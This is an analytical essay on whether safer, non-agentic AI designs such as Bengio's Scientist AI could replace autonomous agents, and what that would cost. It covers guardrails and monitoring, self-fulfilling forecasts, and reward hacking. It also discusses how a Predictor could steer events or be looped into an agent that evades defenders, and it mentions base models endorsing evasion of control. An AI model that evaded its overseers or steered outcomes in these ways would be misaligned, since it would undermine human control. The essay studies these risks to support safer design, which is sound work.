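1. A system that acts for itself will do better at tasks that require action than one that waits for a person to approve each step.
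2. Learning and reasoning also involve actions, such as choosing which examples to study, how long to think, what to look up and which experiment to run.
3. A system that learns from experience how to make these choices will make them better than one that follows fixed rules.
4. Agents will therefore become more intelligent than tools, even at prediction.
5. Since people want more capable and more valuable systems, they will turn tools into agents.

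A learner can need far less data if it chooses what to observe. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses, where every higher dose also works and each test gives a clear answer. A learner that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs about ten tests. A learner that receives results for randomly chosen doses needs about 1,500 on average, because it must see both the lowest dose that works and the one just below it.

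However, the learner that needs only ten tests follows a fixed rule and has no preference about whether the drug works. This is the weak point in Branwen's argument. He shows that good learners make choices, but a system can choose what would be informative without preferring any outcome in the outside world. To get from there to dangerous agents, he also needs two claims: that learning these choices from their results works much better than following a fixed rule, and that a system trained this way will have goals beyond learning.

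The history of language models supports both sides. The most general systems of the early 2020s learned by predicting a fixed body of text and could not choose their data, which counts against the idea that only agents learn well. Developers then gained a great deal of capability by turning these systems into agents. In experiments by Golubev and colleagues, reinforcement learning nearly doubled the share of software faults that a model could repair.

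### How Scientist AI would answer a question

Bengio's proposal, called Scientist AI, has two parts. A *world model* generates causal theories that could explain the available data. An *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

The world model doesn't commit to a single theory. It weights each one by how well it explains the data and how briefly it can be stated. If each extra bit of length halves a theory's initial probability, the weight of theory T given data D is:

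$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\, 2^{-\ell(T)}$$

Here P(D | T) is the probability of the data if the theory is true, and ℓ(T) is the theory's length in bits. To answer a question X, the system averages the theories' predictions of an answer Y:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose two theories explain a hospital's records equally well, but one takes three more bits to state. The shorter theory is 8 (2³) times as probable, so the weights are 8/9 and 1/9. If only the longer theory predicts that a new combination of drugs will be fatal, the system reports a risk of about 11 per cent. A system that used only the more probable theory would report no risk.

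No computer could add up every possible theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues expect it to need relatively little real data, because the world model can generate practice cases. They compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code but supply unlimited games to learn from. But the rules of Go are known in advance, and the rules in a world model have to be learned. The methods they would build on had worked only with short theories in particular fields, and in 2025 they said nobody had yet shown how to scale those methods up.

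*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the question-answering part in more detail and calls it the Predictor. The Predictor can answer immediately or use an *Explainer*, another trained component, which proposes statements that might be relevant to the question. For a mathematical conjecture, these could be the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates whether each statement is true and averages over several sets of them, so a reader can see the statements behind an answer.

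### Keeping goals out

Ordinary language models learn from text written by people with goals, and may copy those goals. To avoid this, the 2026 design labels its data before training. If a novel contains the line "I won't let them switch me off", the Predictor learns from a record that a character said this, with its source and date. It is trained to explain the remark rather than continue it. When someone makes a factual claim, the Explainer must consider the claim's truth as one possible reason they made it. The system can then assess whether something is true separately from what people would say.

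The second safeguard is *consequence-invariant training*, which scores the Predictor on how closely its answers approach the probabilities implied by a fixed dataset, and never on what happens after someone uses an answer. Developers also can't choose among versions by their results in use, because Krueger and colleagues found that such selection can bring back long-term incentives. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder to sustain.

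The rule allows later training runs to include what happened after earlier answers, as long as these events are treated as ordinary observations. The rule would be hard to apply in a company, because managers who keep funding the versions customers like best are selecting systems for the consequences of their answers, even if the training program never uses the sales figures.

Bengio and colleagues don't claim that every training run will succeed. Their theorem limits the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor, one whose use behind a guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond an agreed level:

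$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If randomly initialised Predictors were sorted into groups with similar training error, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate R or C directly, so the theorem is only as reassuring as the arguments that both are small.

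The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues use this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors, and a system is far more likely to acquire one false belief by accident than to make 10,000 independent errors. They answer that training must include enough questions about harm to penalize a systematic error heavily. That should work for harms the developers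 thought to ask about, if the data are good enough to reveal the error.

### A tool for research and a guard for agents

Bengio and colleagues think Scientist AI could help scientists with their research, check the actions of agents, and help researchers work out how to build even more capable AI safely.

In research, the system's probabilities could also guide the choice of experiments. If two theories predict the same result for one experiment but different results for another, the second experiment is more informative. Software can calculate how informative each experiment would be from the predictions, without rewarding the system for any particular result, which partly answers Branwen's point about choosing data.

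As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes a specified harm, and block the action if the risk were too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. It recommends supplementing the Predictor's forecast with independent checks that could detect errors the Predictor misses.

In the 2026 paper, a similar rule applies to the Predictor's own answers. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it gives no answer, and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Small risks can still accumulate. Suppose the threshold is 0.02, each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds, and the effects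 add up. Every answer passes, but together they multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000, which would raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 2 per cent. A developer would also need to limit the total risk.

Silence is also a safe default only when doing nothing is safe, and it may not be safe for an agent to stop halfway through moving a customer database.

Bengio told the Guardian that a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it checks, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If so, a small safety organisation can't supply guardrails for frontier agents without access to computing power on a similar scale.

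### LawZero's work so far

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop this design. He argued that society doesn't need agents to get the benefits of AI, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports. LawZero started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. It planned to demonstrate the method using open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a version at the scale of frontier systems.

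In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* reported on an interview in which Bengio said he was now very convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals. He attributed his confidence to a developing line of work rather than a single discovery.

The formal safety case followed that summer. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes a mathematical argument that training would be extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system under stated conditions. The paper reports no trained Predictor. It specifies what data labelling must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it, and it leaves testing the main assumptions to future work. Some LawZero researchers have also run experiments on existing language models, including a study of whether models can detect noise added to their internal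 activity. This work helps show what current models can detect about their own circumstances, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI works.

Bengio has meanwhile called for companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, in the CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He is confident that a safer design is possible, but evidently not that it will be ready in time.

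### When the answer is a plan

The Predictor estimates probabilities, but users often want to know what to do. A *scaffold*, the ordinary software around the Predictor, could generate a million plans, have the Predictor estimate each one's chance of success and show the user the best. Although the Predictor would remain indifferent to the result, the search would select for whatever raises the estimated chance of success, including steps that make the plan harder to stop, unless the scaffold also counted those steps as harms.

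A large search also finds the Predictor's mistakes. If the Predictor wrongly rates one bad plan in 100,000 as excellent, a search through a million bad plans will find about ten of these errors. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, where a planner finds "false treasures" that exist only in an overconfident model of the world. Averaging over many theories should reduce the problem, because a plan then has to look good under most plausible theories, but it doesn't help when all those theories share the same mistake.

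Yudkowsky's objection to tool AI therefore still partly applies. Scientist AI gives people more control by making the search and its criteria visible in the scaffold, where people can change or stop them. But people still have to write criteria that withstand a powerful search and judge plans they may not understand.

### When a forecast comes true because someone published it

Suppose a bank has a 30 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is 30 per cent. If the forecast is 99 per cent, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises to 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate once published. If training penalised the squared error of forecasts after publication, the expected penalty would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the 30 per cent forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the 99 per cent forecast. The system would learn to cause the run, because the outcome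 is easier to predict when failure is almost certain.

The 2025 proposal avoids this by asking what would happen in a world where the AI didn't exist or had no effect. The answer can't fulfil itself, but it may be wrong about the real world, where people do read forecasts. In the 2026 version, the Predictor instead estimates the effect of publishing each possible forecast, q. A consistent forecast satisfies:

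$$q = Q(y \mid x, \text{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q))$$

Here y is the bank's failure, x is the context, Q is the Predictor's estimate, and "do" means that the scaffold publishes q. Both 0.3 and 0.99 satisfy the equation. The scaffold chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with less expected harm, and publishes 30 per cent. Somebody's choice of rule still affects whether the bank fails, but auditors can inspect that choice because it is written down and not made in the Predictor's training.

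Bengio and colleagues also ask whether a Predictor could steer events when many forecasts are self-fulfilling. In their example, a point moves one step left or right along a line. If the Predictor puts the probability of a move to the right anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent, that becomes the true probability. It could therefore push the point towards a chosen position, such as +5, without making an inaccurate forecast. If the situation is perfectly symmetrical, a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat +5 and −5 alike, so it can't draw the point to +5 from both sides. It could still draw the point to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on symmetries that a real bank or election may not have.

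### When a user builds an agent around it

A user can turn even a perfect Predictor into an agent by asking what someone would do next to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. A short program could do this thousands of times a day. The Predictor has no memory between questions, but the program can store the history and include it in each new question.

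Such an agent would be easier to redirect than one with a learned goal, because its goal is a line of text the operator can edit. But it might not be easier for anyone else to stop, because if the program requests a prediction of what a determined attacker would do, an accurate answer will include evading the defenders. Bengio and colleagues recommend having Scientist AI screen questions and answers for danger, but someone with a full copy could run it without the screen. They accept that technical measures alone can't prevent this and also call for regulation and treaties.

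This case partly supports Branwen's conclusion, since people who want an agent could build one from the best available tool. But the tool is still useful on its own. A hospital that uses the Predictor to compare treatments has no reason to put it in such a loop, and without the loop its system would have no goal of its own.

### Does effectiveness bring drive with it?

MIRI has a more fundamental objection to non-agentic AI than misuse. It argues that training a system to succeed at hard problems reinforces whatever habits produce success, such as trying another route when one fails, acquiring missing resources and not giving up. Together these habits amount to drive, whether or not the developer wanted it. On this view, a developer can't get the effectiveness without the drive, because both come from the same habits.

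Defenders of Scientist AI can answer that these habits become dangerous when training rewards a system for its effects on the world. A Predictor learning from fixed data, like a model learning to predict existing text, can't improve its score by influencing events.

The reply is convincing for simple prediction, but difficult questions also present obstacles within the system's own reasoning. To predict whether a conjecture is true, the Explainer has to find useful ideas, abandon unpromising ones and divide its effort well, and training rewards it for doing so. The 2026 paper also allows the system to use tools such as databases and simulations if they reduce the error on the current question, and suggests that better prediction should be the only measure of success for any component that learns to choose them. Such a component might still learn that more computing time nearly always helps.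 MIRI's objection and Branwen's therefore both apply to the parts of the system that learn to choose, where drive is most likely to appear.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal of this kind, wherever it came from, would be harmful only if it produced a sustained pattern of errors in judging risk, and that such patterns are rare. MIRI has reason to doubt this, because a general drive, like the false belief about flattery, would by itself cause many coordinated errors.

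Evidence from existing language models can't settle the dispute. The base models in Hoscilowicz's experiment sometimes endorsed evading control even when the prompt urged compliance, but this might reflect a drive produced by prediction, imitation of characters in their training text, or a poor grasp of the instruction.

The 2026 paper suggests a test of its theorem. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group those with similar training error and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, while finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because the search might have missed them.

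A more direct experiment would train two copies of the same network on the same fixed set of labelled data, but also reward one copy for how its forecasts turned out after publication. Researchers would then give both copies self-fulfilling questions like the one about the bank, along with tools that offer extra computing time, and repeat the test with larger networks and harder questions. If only the rewarded copy steered events or gathered resources it didn't need, the result would support Bengio. If the other copy also began to do this, and did it more as it became better at prediction, the result would favour MIRI's explanation.

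## How much the alternatives would slow capability progress

Even if a Predictor proved as safe as its designers hope, a company would want to know what it would lose by building one instead of an agent. AI safety researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. The accusation against AI companies assumes that the designs they passed over carried such a tax. The size of the tax also matters, because a company that refused a one-month delay has a weaker excuse than one that refused a five-year delay.

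### Four costs

A safer design can stop a system from learning strategies that work. MONA, for example, might have stopped AlphaGo from learning to play its 37th move. But some of the strategies a safer design prevents are reward hacks, so not all of them are a loss.

How much time supervision takes depends on whether it happens during training or during use. A developer collects training ratings once per model and can have other AI systems do much of the rating. Approvals during use take time on every task, even if the agent has done many similar tasks before.

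An agent that must wait for approvals also does less work unsupervised, so an office can't leave it running overnight. And because AI companies use agents for AI research, a less autonomous agent slows work on its successors, which is the drawback most likely to compound.

| Design | Strategies never learned | Supervision time | Shorter unsupervised work | Slower automation of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
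| Myopic training with an overseer's approval | Those the overseer can't foresee succeeding | High in training | None, unless people also approve steps in use | Some, because hunches are hard to approve in advance |
| Process-based supervision | Those whose steps make no sense to the supervisor | High in training | Some, where people must check each part | Some, because research is hard to divide into steps |
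| Narrow systems | Those that combine skills from several fields | Low within a service, higher between services | Large for work that crosses fields | Small if the developer builds services for research |
| Non-agentic systems | Those a system learns only by acting | High in use, because people decide and act | Large, because the system takes no actions itself | Large, though forecasts can help people choose experiments |

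These entries are judgments based on how the designs work. Nobody appears to have published a frontier-scale comparison of an ordinary agent with one trained using MONA or full process-based supervision, with a Predictor, or with a collection of narrow services. The closest results come from small models, two-step tasks and systems that only ranked finished answers. A company could measure the capability loss from MONA by training two copies of one base model with equal computing power, one on outcomes and one on approval, and giving both the same long tasks. Until somebody does this, any figure for the loss is an assumption, though one can still work out what it would imply.

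### From a shorter horizon to a delay

The most widely used measure of an agent's ability to do long tasks is its *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. METR pays specialists to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon refers to the time skilled people need, and agents usually finish several times faster.

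Suppose the horizon of ordinary agents doubles every D months, and a safer design always has a horizon shorter by a factor of k. The safer design then reaches the ordinary agent's present horizon, H₀, after t months:

$$\frac{H_0\,2^{t/D}}{k} = H_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = D\log_2 k$$

If the ordinary agent has a horizon of 16 hours and the safer agent has one of 4 hours, k is 4. The safer agent's horizon must double twice to match the ordinary agent's current horizon.

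Estimates of D differ. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and got 89 days for models released since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, fitted METR's data at an 80 per cent success rate and got 4.2 months, or 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included. The table gives the resulting delays in months.

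| Doubling time | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 23 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the cut in the horizon, so a tenfold cut would set progress back by less than two years even at the slowest of these rates.

The doubling times are less certain than they look in the table. METR's earlier set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for the same period, and only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the new set have measured human times. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for its own security tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which would shorten the delay for k = 4 from 16 months to about 9.

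Errors in the human times also matter. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them could lower the 50 per cent horizons of frontier models by about 30 per cent, though it couldn't rule out reductions anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent. An error that inflates both designs' horizons equally cancels out of k but can still distort D. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, which is one doubling every 3.7 months. If only the later figure should be 30 per cent lower, the doubling time becomes 4.7 months and the delay for k = 4 grows from 7.5 months to 9.5.

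A penalty measured on software may not apply to other work. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer as a person would. METR also leaves out long tasks that people could easily split up, so it counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Process-based systems and collections of services should lose least on work that divides easily, so METR's measure would overstate the penalty for a customer with a lot of such work.

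### If progress slows

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. In general, the delay is the time ordinary agents take to improve by a factor of k from their present level. Suppose k stays at 4, with ordinary agents now at 16 hours and the safer design at 4. If each doubling has taken four months until now, the safer design matches the ordinary agent of eight months ago. But if the next two doublings take six and nine months, it will need 15 months to reach 16 hours. If ordinary agents stopped improving at 32 hours, the safer design would stop at 8 and never reach 16.

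*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to expect a slowdown. Better algorithms have historically depended on ever more computing power, and shortages of electricity or capital may limit its growth. A slowdown would leave more time for research on the safer design, and any success in that research would reduce k.

### Thirty-two approvals

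A time horizon measures what an agent can do, not how much of a person's time it needs. Suppose an agent does a task that would take a skilled person eight hours, and someone must approve every step. If each step covers 15 minutes of human work and takes three minutes to approve, the 32 approvals take 96 minutes. Human time falls from 480 minutes to 96, so the saving is at most fivefold, however fast or capable the agent is.

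If a person checks every step, the speedup is at most the time a step takes by hand divided by the time needed to check it. Hour-long steps raise this limit above fivefold only if a person can check each one in less than 12 minutes. If the person rejects four of 32 fifteen-minute steps and does them by hand, the extra hour reduces the speedup from fivefold to about threefold.

Some companies already use agents more heavily than this would allow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. If an agent needs two hours for the eight-hour task, a person must spend 96 minutes approving its work. Someone who did nothing else could supervise 1.25 agent-workdays per day, so OpenAI would have to cut its use of agents by more than half, and its researchers would have no time left for research.

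Approving steps in training would take far longer. Golubev and colleagues trained a software agent on more than 72,000 runs. If each run needed 96 minutes of approvals, one pass over a modest set of tasks would take about 116,000 hours, or a year's work for 58 people. A developer using MONA on long tasks would therefore need AI overseers to give nearly all the approvals. This would replace salaries with computing costs, but it would encourage the reward hacking that discouraged DeepSeek from using step rewards.

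### When review can't keep up

At some software companies, AI has begun to produce work faster than people can check it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the bottleneck that keeps companies from benefiting from AI and people who want humans accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

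The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) counted the pull requests of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it is added to the software. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, they attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, though they can't determine the exact size because developers chose when to start using it.

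The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Insisting on human review would have delayed output. Instead, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with any comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

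Human review therefore limited output only while the company required it. Dropping the requirement doesn't seem to have hurt the company much, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. But that measure misses slower damage, such as code that no one on staff understands. It is also weak evidence about approvals meant for safety, which have to catch rare events like an agent's attempt to leave its test environment.

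*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source software for AI research. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, and human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds. So human review, which step-by-step approval depends on, is already declining in a field where mistakes could affect later AI systems.

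OpenAI found that in the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. It used an AI classifier to judge this and left out tasks with uncertain results. Ordinary agents were therefore not really working unsupervised for a whole day, so 32 approvals should be compared with one or a few interventions rather than none. The difference is still large, because a researcher who steps in when something looks wrong doesn't have to read every step that went well.

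Joe Benton, a researcher who recently left Anthropic, said that companies train their models at a scale where there was "no way to oversee them", Cyprus Mail reports. Benton gave no figures and was arguing for slower development, but the 116,000 hours of approvals for a small project support his claim. If he is right, supervising every step looks like so much extra work largely because companies now supervise so few steps.

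### When supervision pays for itself

Requiring approvals can also save a person time overall. Suppose an unsupervised agent completes the eight-hour task in half of its attempts. A person spends 15 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and does the whole job by hand if the agent has failed. This takes 15 + 0.5 × 480 = 255 minutes on average. If 32 approvals, taking 96 minutes in total, catch mistakes early enough to raise the success rate to 90 per cent, the average falls to 96 + 0.1 × 480 = 144 minutes.

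The two methods take the same amount of time when the unsupervised agent succeeds in about 73 per cent of attempts. Above that rate, the approvals take more time than they save. Since each generation of agents succeeds more often at tasks of a given length, supervision that saves time this year may slow down the same tasks next year. It would then save time only on longer tasks, where the newer agents still often fail.

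A company can also supervise selectively. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a time horizon of just over two hours, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned to tell these groups apart could let the agent run alone on the tasks it always completes, give people the ones it always fails, and approve steps only on the rest.

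There is some evidence that unreliable AI wastes work. A field study cited by He and colleagues found that experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower with AI, although it tested older tools, and experiments on isolated tasks had found people 21 to 56 per cent faster. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Some of what outcome-based training adds is evidently skill at passing automatic tests, and customers lose nothing if a safer design lacks that skill. Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision gave better results than outcome supervision in competition mathematics, but only for choosing among finished solutions.

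Ordinary agents also cause delays when they go wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes Pachocki as expecting progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If companies do hold back agents that they can't monitor, a design that is easier to monitor has less of a disadvantage. But two weeks is far less than the 6 to 14 months that a fourfold penalty implies, so incidents would have to cause much more delay before the alternatives became faster.

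### The cost of acting alone

A company that adopted a slower design alone would fall behind its rivals and perhaps behind open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. The four-month gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

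A leading developer could therefore accept a delay of about four months before open models caught up with it. If horizons double every four months, it could halve its agents' horizon (k = 2) within that limit. It could accept a k of about 2.6 if the doubling time is 89 days, but only about 1.5 if it is seven months. At k = 4 and a four-month doubling time, its agents would be roughly four months behind the open models. The comparison is rough because Epoch's index combines many benchmarks and doesn't measure time horizons. The open models' lag also depends on the field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

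How much business the company would lose is harder to estimate. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says most enterprise customers don't use the most advanced models anyway. But the same article reports that the top 1 per cent of businesses provide the vast majority of AI companies' enterprise revenue. Those businesses may well care most about having the newest model, so a developer could keep most of its customers and still lose much of its income.

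If all the leading companies switched to the alternative designs together, none would fall behind the others, as in the race example where both developers build the controllable design. The makers of open models could still overtake them within months unless those makers switched too. Mayank Kejriwal, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told PYMNTS that slowing a handful of leading firms "will not stop progress globally".

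A change of design would not leave a company's chips idle. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. A company could presumably switch its computers to a safer design just as quickly, but it could also switch them to another general agent, so restricting one model may do little to slow the company.

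### Whether an early delay would grow

The delay formula treats the safer design as a fixed distance behind, but AI systems now help to build their successors. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is high when a developer needs little computing power to train a model to a given level. Capability, C, is how able the resulting model is. Better algorithms raise capability, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. Progress in algorithms speeds up by itself, without more staff or chips, if

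$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Ȧ is the rate at which algorithms improve. The first term measures the effect of past discoveries on new ones and is usually less than 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second measures the feedback loop through AI capability.

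Suppose one developer's algorithms are four times as efficient as another's, and both have the same staff and chips. If the left side is 1.5, the leader's algorithms improve at twice the other's percentage rate (4^0.5), and the gap widens. If it is 0.5, they improve at half the other's rate, and the gap narrows.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an early lead in AI would widen by itself if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the gain since coding agents arrived at roughly 9 per cent, which is still below that level. They stress that this figure has been rising and that the calculation is very uncertain, partly because it relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity.

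Even below the threshold, a developer whose design slows research falls further behind over time. Suppose agents let an ordinary developer do two months' worth of research every month, while a safer developer does one and a half. After a year they have done 24 and 18 months' worth, and the safer developer needs four more months to reach its rival's current level. After two years it needs eight. A developer that started four months late, but then did research in the same way and with the same resources at each stage, would stay four months behind.

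Bottlenecks could limit how much the alternatives slow capability progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total would fall only from $100 million to $50 million, so a developer that gave up AI's help with it would pay at most twice as much as its rival. Researchers' time, or the chips they need for experiments, could limit progress in a similar way. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal part of what its agents produce and that people set its research priorities, so its research still depends on human judgment.

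The loss would be much greater if AI learned to do the remaining parts too, and a developer might not notice when that happened. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a threshold close to the one in Cunningham and colleagues' model, and concludes that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI has passed it. The paper also finds that delays in feedback affect how soon the change becomes visible. A company could therefore accept what looks like a delay of a few months and learn only later that its rival's research had begun to accelerate by itself.

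## What the laboratories knew, said and chose

A safer design's drawbacks explain why a company passed it over only if the people in charge knew of the design and rejected it because of those drawbacks. These two conditions are the second and fourth premises of the accusation. The evidence consists of charters, policies, essays by company leaders, and decisions to train, release or hold back models. Decisions are usually better evidence than statements because companies give something up when they make them, but outsiders mostly learn of these decisions from the companies.

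### Autonomy as the goal

In April 2018, OpenAI published a Charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the company as "all-in on AGI". OpenAI therefore wanted autonomy before anyone was selling language-model agents, which suggests that later rivalry was not its only reason. A collection of Drexler's services, with people setting the goals, might not have met the Charter's definition. But the definition doesn't specify how to train such systems, and an agent trained with MONA could still be highly autonomous in use.

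OpenAI also wrote that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a project qualified. Demystify's blog post *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 leave out this promise.

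The Charter also commits OpenAI to being at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. That aim conflicts with caution whenever caution would cause OpenAI to fall behind.

### What the companies knew about other designs

The companies knew about the alternatives because their own researchers developed several of them. Christiano, who described approval-directed agents in 2014, later worked at OpenAI. Google DeepMind's researchers compared process and outcome supervision in 2022 and later developed MONA, and OpenAI's researchers made a similar comparison in 2023. Hubinger, who defended myopic systems in the debate with Ngo, later joined Anthropic.

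The second premise is true if it means that the companies knew of research that might lead to a more controllable design, but it is much harder to defend if it means they knew of a design that could do a general agent's work. Google DeepMind had a working narrow system for protein prediction. For software repair and office work, the companies had only experiments with grids, two-step tasks and mathematics problems to draw on, and MONA's developers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025.

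### Scaling to stay at the frontier

Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* explains OpenAI's research direction. Around 2017, several of the company's projects kept improving as they used more computing power. OpenAI then sought much more computing power than it had planned and concentrated on a few methods that scaled well. Pachocki writes that the company believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. Outcome-based training suited that strategy better than any method that needed a person to judge every step, no matter how safe that method was.

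In mid-2023, OpenAI became convinced through a project called RLSlow that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. Pachocki recalls spending that night at the office with a colleague, thinking about the prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes and how to alert people to it. He wrote this three years later, and people tend to overestimate their past foresight. If the account is accurate, though, the people leading this work understood the stakes when they went ahead.

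By September 2026, OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Pachocki again calls this the only way to remain at the frontier. He adds that greatly accelerating the research may not be the right collective choice for the research community, especially in the short term. His position resembles that of a developer in the race example, who builds the fast agent but would prefer that both developers held back. It also depends on wanting to remain at the frontier, since a company willing to be second would have had more options.

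Pachocki also says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more effort, but does not prioritise this because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a LessWrong commentary, takes him to mean that people can steer progress and have mostly steered it towards self-improvement. This undermines any claim that technology alone decides which abilities arrive first. It is weaker evidence for the fourth premise, because a mathematics model would probably also have learned from outcomes. OpenAI was choosing between uses of the same method, and safety research was part of its reason.

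### Anthropic's conditional restraint

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0, from February 2026. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

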